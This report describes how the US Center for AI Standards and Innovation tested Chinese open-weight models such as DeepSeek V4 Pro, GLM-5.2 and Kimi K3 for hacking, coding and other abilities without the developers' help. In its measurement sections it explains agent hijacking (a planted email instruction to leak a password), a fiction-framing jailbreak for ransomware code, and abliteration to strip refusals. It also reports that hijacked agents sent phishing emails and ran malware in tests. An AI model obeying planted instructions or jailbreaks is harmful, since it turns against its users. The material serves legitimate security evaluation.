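# CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models without the developers' cooperation

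## The US institute, its mandate and the Chinese models it tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The evaluations compare these models with American ones, mainly on ability and security, and in some cases on political content, price and popularity. CAISI could do most of this without asking the companies, because they let anyone download their models.

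### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would suggest ways to make them safer.

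On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Much of CAISI's task list resembled the old institute's work, such as making agreements with developers and testing for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. But the department also told CAISI to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international AI competition. CAISI also had to search adversaries' systems for security holes, foreign influence and backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a system to set off later.

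The office took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. The mission list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost identical to the 2025 list, with "SI" replacing "AI".

Nothing in CAISI's mandate lets it compel a company to hand over a model, allow a laboratory inspection or delay a release. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, as are the standards it helps industry write.

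American developers cooperate with CAISI anyway, and it signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. NIST's list of CAISI news includes no testing agreement with a Chinese company.

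### DeepSeek R1 and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and let anyone download it. Specialists had followed the company for some time, but according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open models, the wider American debate "did not see the lab's success coming". Investors were also surprised, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Developers started using R1, and *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's announcement of the first evaluation, credits the model with driving the adoption of Chinese models generally.

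The evidence that R1 prompted CAISI's new work is circumstantial but fairly good. Lutnick's June statement does not mention DeepSeek, but it adds foreign adoption and international competition to the office's tasks less than five months after R1 came out. CAISI also included R1 in its first evaluation of Chinese models, although R1 was eight months old by then and DeepSeek had newer models. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew a similar connection for the White House plan that followed in July, describing the plan's instruction on Chinese models as "clearly focused on increasingly popular models from Chinese developers".

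America's AI Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces most of it in plain text. The plan consists of recommended actions for federal agencies, so it doesn't require DeepSeek or anyone else to cooperate with a test. It mentions evaluations of Chinese models in two places.

In a chapter on free speech and "American values", the White House told CAISI to conduct research and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models (the most capable of their time) for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In a much later chapter on national security, it told CAISI to assess vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of competition. These later tasks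 repeat Lutnick's June list and include no instruction to publish anything.

On a strict reading, the White House asked CAISI to publish its tests of political content but only to conduct the others. When NIST released the first evaluation, it described the order more broadly, as one to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), with no limit on their subject. The plan does not forbid CAISI to publish more, and outsiders benefit from the extra results. But under the strict reading, someone in the administration chose to publish the hacking scores and price comparisons.

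The White House also thought that downloadable models "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in academic research, and it wanted the leading ones to be American. It argued that, because the United States was ahead, the dangers in American frontier models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. If that is right, measuring how far Chinese models trail gives a government a rough idea of how long it has before a dangerous ability appears in a model that nobody can withdraw once it is released.

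### Why CAISI did not need permission

A trained language model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some developers publish these weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then alter the model and run it outside the developer's own app or programming interface, as Stanford HAI explains.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai's service. Nobody outside the company could do this with a closed-weight model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People can reach that model only through a service run by the developer or a partner, and the operator can log, filter or refuse their queries.

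Running the weights directly also rules out the possibility that a company's filter affected the results. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, a news report on the 2025 tests, makes this point about censorship, which in a locally run model appears to come from the model itself. Other people can also repeat the work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2.

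The arrangement has drawbacks. CAISI sees many American models before release, when the developer can still fix problems. It normally gets a Chinese open-weight model on the same day as everyone else, and by the time it has finished testing, copies have spread around the world. Criminals can also alter the weights, just as evaluators can. CAISI noted that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

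Access still depends on when the developer publishes. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 but planned to withhold the weights until 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. They said that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" restricted them to a selection of tests, but did not explain how they had accessed the model.

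### What CAISI measures

Most of the evaluations rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. OTIS-AIME 2025, for example, has 30 hard school-competition mathematics problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. When tasks are public, a model may have seen them in training, inflating its score, so CAISI also uses some held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public. One is PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI runs American models, called reference models, on the same tasks for comparison.

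Some tasks need an agent, which is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as email, files or a command line. For example, an agent given a bug report can open the code, find the fault, edit the file and run the program again to see whether the repair worked.

Agent hijacking means planting instructions in data that an AI agent reads, to turn the agent against its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their email when one of the messages contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the sender has hijacked it. In CAISI's 2025 tests, which took place in a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login details.

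In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a user who has been refused help with ransomware might ask for a scene in a novel where a character dictates the code. Developers can train the model to refuse (model-level safeguards) and run filters around it that block bad requests or answers (system-level safeguards). A company that offers an open-weight model through its own service can add filters there, but the downloadable model does not include them.

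### The published evaluations

| Published | Model and developer | What the evaluation covered | US reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Hacking, software engineering, science and knowledge, mathematics; agent hijacking; jailbreaks; Chinese Communist Party narratives; cost; adoption | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| 12 December 2025 (tested in November) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Hacking, software engineering, science and knowledge, mathematics; censorship in four languages; downloads | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
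| 1 May 2026 (tested in April) | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics; cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| 17 July 2026 (report dated 8 July) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Hacking, software engineering, science and knowledge, mathematics; agent hijacking; refusal of hacking and biology requests, with and without jailbreaks | Mainly GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview; also Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for security and safeguards |
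| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Hacking only, jointly with UK AISI | Leading closed-weight US models |

OpenAI developed the GPT models and gpt-oss, and Anthropic developed the Opus models and Mythos Preview. Gpt-oss is the only open-weight model among the American models named here, so most of the comparisons are between a Chinese model that anyone can download and an American model whose weights are private.

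Hacking is the only subject that all five evaluations cover. The White House's Action Plan expressly asked CAISI to publish on just one topic, political content, but the 2026 reports leave it out. CAISI had covered it in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation and again when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's page on DeepSeek V4 Pro also omits hijacking and jailbreaks, so it does not show whether DeepSeek's security has improved since 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is explicitly a first look, based on a small set of benchmarks.

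The five evaluations also cover few companies. Stanford HAI notes that Alibaba's Qwen models are widely used around the world, yet Qwen appears in the evaluations only as a point of comparison, in the censorship test of Kimi K2 Thinking.

NIST's list of CAISI news also includes an item on a later model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls.

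### Independence and purpose

Testing a model without its developer's cooperation has a real advantage, because the developer cannot steer the evaluator. But the evaluator also has nobody to ask when a score looks suspiciously low. Comparisons with American models may also be uneven when the American companies will switch off safeguards on request. Whether an evaluator can measure a model properly without the developer's help could easily depend on the kind of test, since a wrong setting that barely affects a mathematics score might ruin a long hacking task.

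CAISI is part of NIST, a measurement agency. When NIST announced the agreements of May 2026, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. CAISI's official tasks also include working to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". One office can do both jobs honestly. Whether CAISI has done so depends on which models it tested, which American models it compared them with, what it published and left out, and how officials then described the results. Those choices might be suited to finding out how dangerous the Chinese models are, or to showing that America is winning.

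## How the tests were run without the developers

GLM-5.2 is the best example because CAISI documented its work on that model more fully than its work on DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3. CAISI used its own tests and Z.ai's published results, and it listed no correspondence with the company. Developers normally tell testers how to load a model or how long to let it think, but CAISI had to find these details in public documents or work them out.

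### Setting up GLM-5.2

Downloading a model's weights is easier than running the model, which requires suitable chips and software that feeds in text and collects the output. Companies that sell access to a model run it for their customers, but CAISI ran the models itself, on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips.

CAISI then had to choose between two versions of the model. One stores each weight as a 16-bit number (FP16) and the other rounds it to 8 bits (FP8). The rounding, which engineers call quantization, halves the memory the weights take up but can make the answers worse. CAISI chose FP8 because it "seems to be the version that Z.ai itself serves for users". It based this on a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' queries on to companies hosting models. Z.ai could have told CAISI which version it serves. Still, the choice was reasonable, because FP8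 is probably what Z.ai's customers get.

CAISI followed the developer's recommendations for the other settings, which covered how much text the model can take in at once, how long a reply can be, and how much randomness goes into choosing each word. CAISI also used the recommended system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request), kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it as it worked, and set its thinking level to the maximum.

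Testers can easily choose the wrong settings. On its Hugging Face page for a later model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai recommends changing the "clear_thinking" setting from its default for chat. Judging by its name, the setting deletes earlier reasoning. A tester who used the chat value in a long programming task might leave the model without the reasoning behind its previous steps. Z.ai also used slightly different randomness settings for two of its own benchmarks, so testers don't always have a single recommended configuration to copy.

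The mathematics tests provide the clearest evidence of how much this matters. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.2 included a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer, and then its confidence as a percentage. CAISI found that scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without that prompt. With it, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025, slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 97.1%. A drop of that size would have put GLM-5.2 at about 89–94%, clearly behind DeepSeek V4 Pro.

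Three lines of instructions changed the score by more than the gap between two leading Chinese models, and CAISI did not explain why. The format may have made final answers easier for the scoring software to find, or Z.ai may have trained the model on it. It is unclear whether CAISI gave the same prompt to the other models.

CAISI deserves some credit for using the prompt, since an evaluator that wanted GLM-5.2 to look bad could have left it out. But CAISI could use it only because Z.ai had published it. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, and so no notes on how it had run any hacking tests. If its engineers knew of a prompt that helped the model with hacking tasks, CAISI had no obvious way to find out.

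### Scaffolds and token budgets

For most agent tasks, CAISI used the standard ReAct agent in Inspect, a testing toolkit from UK AISI. This simple scaffold lets a model reason, use a tool, read the result and repeat. An agent may take hundreds of steps, whereas a mathematics question needs one reply, so someone has to decide when the agent must stop.

The limit was a budget of "weighted tokens". Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. CAISI counted three quantities at different rates:

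- output tokens, which the model writes, at 100%
- unique input tokens, at 23%
- total input tokens, at 2%

The last two differ because an agent typically rereads the whole history of the task at every step, so the total grows much faster than the amount of new material. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and receives 400,000 unique tokens of input, but rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted use is 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000, or 692,000 tokens.

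That agent could continue on PortBench or on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, where the budget was one million weighted tokens. It would already have used up the 500,000 allowed on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The weights seem to roughly reflect price. By CAISI's figures for GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charged about 17% as much for new input as for output, and under 2% as much for input its servers had already stored.

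ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working attacks on a browser component, had a different limit, 300 messages per task. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and tuned the scaffold to closely match the public version.

Giving every model the same scaffold and budget makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't show each model at its best. A model that writes at length before acting will use up its budget sooner than a terse one, and some models may work better in a scaffold designed by their own developer. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and budget. This was true of both American and Chinese models.

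Even CAISI's own figures varied slightly. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment, with a margin of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published later in July. UK AISI and CAISI did not explain the difference. It is too small to change any conclusion about GLM-5.2, but it suggests that a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

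UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* raises a similar concern. It says the testers' set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because they had not tried to optimise it for those models. The testers did check the effect of a larger token budget. They first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on a set of short hacking tasks, and later ran a larger set with 50 million per task. The open-weight models still matched the same closed-weight ones, which suggests that the rankings hold with a larger budget, at least for short hacking tasks.

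### Checking for mistakes

CAISI's main way of checking that it had set up a model correctly was to repeat tests for which the developer had published a score. If the two scores agree, the model is probably running as the developer intended. For GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It used the comparison to rule out configuration errors and to verify that the FP8 rounding had not significantly harmed the model's performance.

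The check would very likely reveal a corrupted download, the wrong prompt format or badly damaged weights, because these would lower a score on hard science questions. But both tests use self-contained questions, so they don't show whether the model can use tools properly over hundreds of steps. If CAISI's server had garbled the model's commands or lost its earlier reasoning halfway through a task, the hacking scores might have dropped while the GPQA-Diamond score looked normal.

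CAISI did not list Z.ai's figures next to its own, so readers cannot judge how closely the two sets matched. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported a check on only one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond.

A better check would be to reproduce a developer's score on a long agent task. This is harder because the developer may have used its own scaffold and a bigger budget, and either could cause a mismatch. If Z.ai had cooperated, it and CAISI could have compared records of individual runs and found the step where they diverged. For hacking, hijacking and refusals, CAISI had no published GLM-5.2 scores to reproduce.

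The case for CAISI's set-up is strong for question-and-answer tests but only moderate for agent tasks. A hidden fault in an agent test would tend to lower a model's score, since configuration errors rarely make a model better at hacking.

### Kimi K3 and the other models

CAISI used a similar procedure for its other evaluations of open-weight models. TechRepublic reported that in 2025 CAISI ran DeepSeek's three models from local copies of the weights. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI referred readers to the methods in its report on those DeepSeek models. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own H200 and B200 chips, with the same Inspect agent and token budgets it later used for GLM-5.2. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai was due to release the weights.

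Kimi K3 is the exception, because the joint assessment came out four days before the weights were due on 27 July. At launch, outsiders could not yet "inspect, modify or run the model themselves", according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). UK AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

The weights were available by the time the institutes updated the page on 12 August, but they still referred vaguely to Kimi K3's "hosting setup" and did not explain how they had accessed the model. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* repeated the reference without adding detail.

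The testers most likely used Moonshot's own service. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote at launch that Kimi K3 was available through the company's website and API. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quoted an expert who expected major outside hosts to offer the model only after the weights came out.

This would also explain why the institutes ran so few tests. If they had run private benchmarks through Moonshot's service, they would have revealed the tasks to Moonshot, which could then have used them in training. UK AISI had avoided developers' own services when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

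Moonshot might also have given the institutes private access, which would make this the only evaluation done with a Chinese developer's help. Or the institutes might have used another host. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter by the evening of 27 July, which may mean that some had received the weights early.

The phrase "hosting setup" could also refer to the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 8 bits each would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips, not counting the memory needed to run the model.

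The institutes should state whether they tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service or on a private copy, because readers need to know whether Moonshot could watch or filter the tests. This is particularly important because the institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. That finding covers the company's own filters as well as the model if the institutes used Moonshot's service, but only the model if they ran a private copy.

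### Help from the American developers

CAISI used the American models through cloud services, since it had no weights to download. To compare their abilities with GLM-5.2's, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, although the refusals trained into the models remained. It did the same with the closed-weight American models in the Kimi K3 assessment.

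An ordinary customer cannot switch these filters off, so CAISI needed the consent of Anthropic and OpenAI. For Mythos Preview, it probably needed permission to use the model at all. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explained in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company had limited the release to selected security defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

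CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models rest partly on cooperation from American developers, who compete with the Chinese developers. NIST describes collaboration with leading American developers as part of the task that President Trump gave CAISI through the Action Plan.

Switching the filters off probably made the comparison of abilities fairer, because the copy of GLM-5.2 on CAISI's servers has no outside filter. If GPT-5.5's filter had blocked half of the hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 would have looked less capable than it is, and GLM-5.2 would have seemed closer to the American frontier.

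American companies have a working relationship with CAISI and can presumably point out a wrong setting or a suspicious score before publication, while Z.ai can only complain afterward. CAISI has not said whether Anthropic or OpenAI advised it on how to run these tests. Access to a developer also doesn't prevent every problem. CAISI dropped one benchmark from its cost comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini because of technical trouble with the OpenAI model.

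The other concerns secrecy. PortBench is a held-out benchmark, and when CAISI runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai never sees the tasks. When CAISI runs GPT-5.5, the tasks pass through a service that OpenAI or a cloud partner operates. In principle the operator could keep them, and a developer could use them to train a later American model. There is no evidence that this has happened, and CAISI's agreements may forbid it. But a held-out benchmark is still better protected from the Chinese companies than from the American ones. CAISI would do well to publish the terms of its agreements.

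CAISI reversed the arrangement for its tests of security and refusals. It left the filters on for the American models, to match what the public gets, and added none to the Chinese models, to match what someone gets by hosting the weights. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between a self-hosted GLM-5.2 and a subscription to GPT-5.5. But it is weak evidence of which company trained its model to refuse better, because the American models had an extra layer of protection.

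### What the weights allow, and what they leave out

Having the weights gives an evaluator advantages that even a cooperative developer may not offer. CAISI can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same version, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time. Private hosting also sends no data back to the developer, as UK AISI noted, so the developer cannot recognise a test and make the model behave better during it.

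Evaluators can also alter the weights, for example through abliteration, a technique that makes the model stop refusing requests. Criminals can use it too, so testing altered versions is realistic.

CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measured how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. This limit probably matters less for the hacking scores, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks in UK AISI's tests, mainly those that involved taking software apart to see how it works, and UK AISI got around the refusals by asking again.

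An evaluator cannot tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. DeepSeek has disclosed some of this information. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not intentionally added such material in the final phase of pre-training. The report found that this disclosure did not distinguish data DeepSeek had collected from the web itself from data it had taken from existing public datasets. CAISI, like everyone else outside the company, cannot be sure whether a public benchmark was in the training data.

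The weights also don't include any filters the developer runs on its own service, and CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Most people who use a chatbot never download any weights, so for them this is a large gap in the testing. CAISI could have filled part of it by testing the service through an account, but the company would then have been able to see CAISI's questions.

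### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Evaluators also cannot learn about a developer's internal testing from the weights, and Chinese developers publish little of it. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a Reuters report on an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and in only nine of these was the result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

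The 3.6% figure may make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. An average of 95 releases per company must include many minor versions, and few developers anywhere would write a separate safety report for each of those. The summary also gives no equivalent count for American companies. A count limited to each company's leading models would be more informative. But nine results at launch, across nine companies and almost six years, is very few by any reasonable count.

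The companies may have tested their models without saying so, as the summary notes. Chinese institutions also do some testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a scheme run by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, in which companies can register their models for assessment. CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. If CAICT publishes detailed scores and methods, CAISI could use them to check its own set-up, but a certificate alone would not help much.

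Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, but it reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Z.ai built both models on the same base and attributed the improvement to later training.

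## Capability benchmarks and the estimate of months behind

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. To get this figure, it combined each model's results on hacking puzzles, software bugs, science questions, abstract puzzles and school mathematics into one score, then converted the gap between scores into time. The estimate depends on choices made in both steps.

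### The 2025 scores

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, used 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and CAISI also used these to compare costs. According to NIST, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks".

That could mean 20 percentage points or a fifth more tasks. Scores for the same models in CAISI's December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking make it possible to check. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40.0% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, V3.1 solved 36.7% and Opus 4 solved 66.7%. Both gaps exceed 20% on either reading. On SWE-Bench Verified, though, V3.1 solved 54.8% and Opus 4 solved 66.7%, a difference of 12 points, or 22% more tasks. For software engineering, then,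 the claim probably holds only as a ratio, unless the gap was much wider on Breakpoint, an older software benchmark missing from the December table.

The result also depends heavily on which American model is used. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks in the December table and lost on the two hacking benchmarks. Someone choosing a model to run on their own servers in late 2025 might reasonably have preferred DeepSeek's for everything except hacking.

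Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench but no higher on Cybench. On SMT 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 93.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8%. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, which seems fair, but a reader could not have worked out from eight percentages how far it was behind American models.

### One score for each model

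By May 2026 CAISI had begun publishing an overall ability estimate for each model alongside its table of scores. It based the estimate on item response theory (IRT), a technique from exam research. Suppose one student gets 70% on a hard exam and another gets 80% on an easy one. The percentages alone don't show who is better. IRT estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student at the same time, as long as the exams overlap enough. In CAISI's version, the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks.

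CAISI used a simple form of IRT with one number per model and one per task. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so a strong model facing a hard task can have the same chance as a weak model facing an easy one.

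CAISI starts with a grid of each model's results on each task, then fits the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain those results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves several such tasks gets a high ability. For the V4 Pro evaluation, the grid covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI weighted the five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equally, and did the same for the benchmarks within each domain.

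CAISI then put the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a 95% margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance of success. GPT-5.5's chance would be about 61% on a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, and about 99% on an easier task that V4 Pro solves nine times in ten.

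A large difference in ability can produce a modest difference in benchmark scores, so GPT-5.5 may score well below 93% on a benchmark where V4 Pro scores 50%. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, for example, 40 might be so easy that both models always solve them and 40 so hard that neither ever does. If V4 Pro solves the other 20 half the time, it scores 50% overall. If GPT-5.5 solves 93% of those 20, it still scores only about 59% overall.

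V4 Pro's score was much closer to that of GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper model, which scored 749. The two models' intervals overlap (772 to 828 for V4 Pro and 703 to 795 for GPT-5.4 mini). V4 Pro is probably better, but CAISI's data do not establish that. Opus 4.6, at 999, is clearly ahead of both.

### From points to months

To estimate how many months V4 Pro lagged behind American models, CAISI looked for the one with the most similar scores. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, about eight months before the evaluation. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's leading models and found that the American line was ahead by roughly the same amount.

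In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI counted a model as part of the frontier only if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. It then fitted a straight line to each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1 because reasoning models began with that model.

The scores' margins of error make little difference to the estimated lag. If GPT-5 was at about 800 points, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of 28 points shifts the lag by only about two weeks in either direction. The choice of benchmarks, which the margins don't cover, could easily shift it more.

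Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI did not estimate how many months behind this put GLM-5.2, but the two release dates are about six months apart.

The scores don't really support the conclusion that China caught up by two months between April and June. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking that CAISI reported for both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 was slightly better on five, and V4 Pro was slightly better on PortBench. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5.

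Part of the difference could come from hacking, where GLM-5.2 did better, and part from a change in the tests. The May evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5. CAISI left the whole abstract reasoning domain, including ARC-AGI-2, out of the GLM-5.2 report and refitted the scores with 15 benchmarks. Removing a subject that a Chinese model does badly in tends to make Chinese models look closer to the frontier. CAISI could settle the question by publishing V4 Pro's lag from the July fit.

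### The developers' own scores

DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look more capable than CAISI's evaluation did. CAISI noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

| Benchmark | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
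| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | not available | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
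| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

DeepSeek's claim had some basis. Even in CAISI's tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond. A company reporting only those five results could honestly say that its model matched Opus 4.6. But V4 Pro scored well below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek's report did not include.

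Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 were about programming. CAISI quoted the company's description of the model as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 41.7% (±4.5 points) on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in May.

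GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, by 75.3% to 87.1%, so CAISI's evidence against Z.ai's claim doesn't depend entirely on a private test. Z.ai could fairly reply that it had claimed parity "under similar token consumption" and might have used other coding benchmarks or a better scaffold.

### How much depends on three benchmarks

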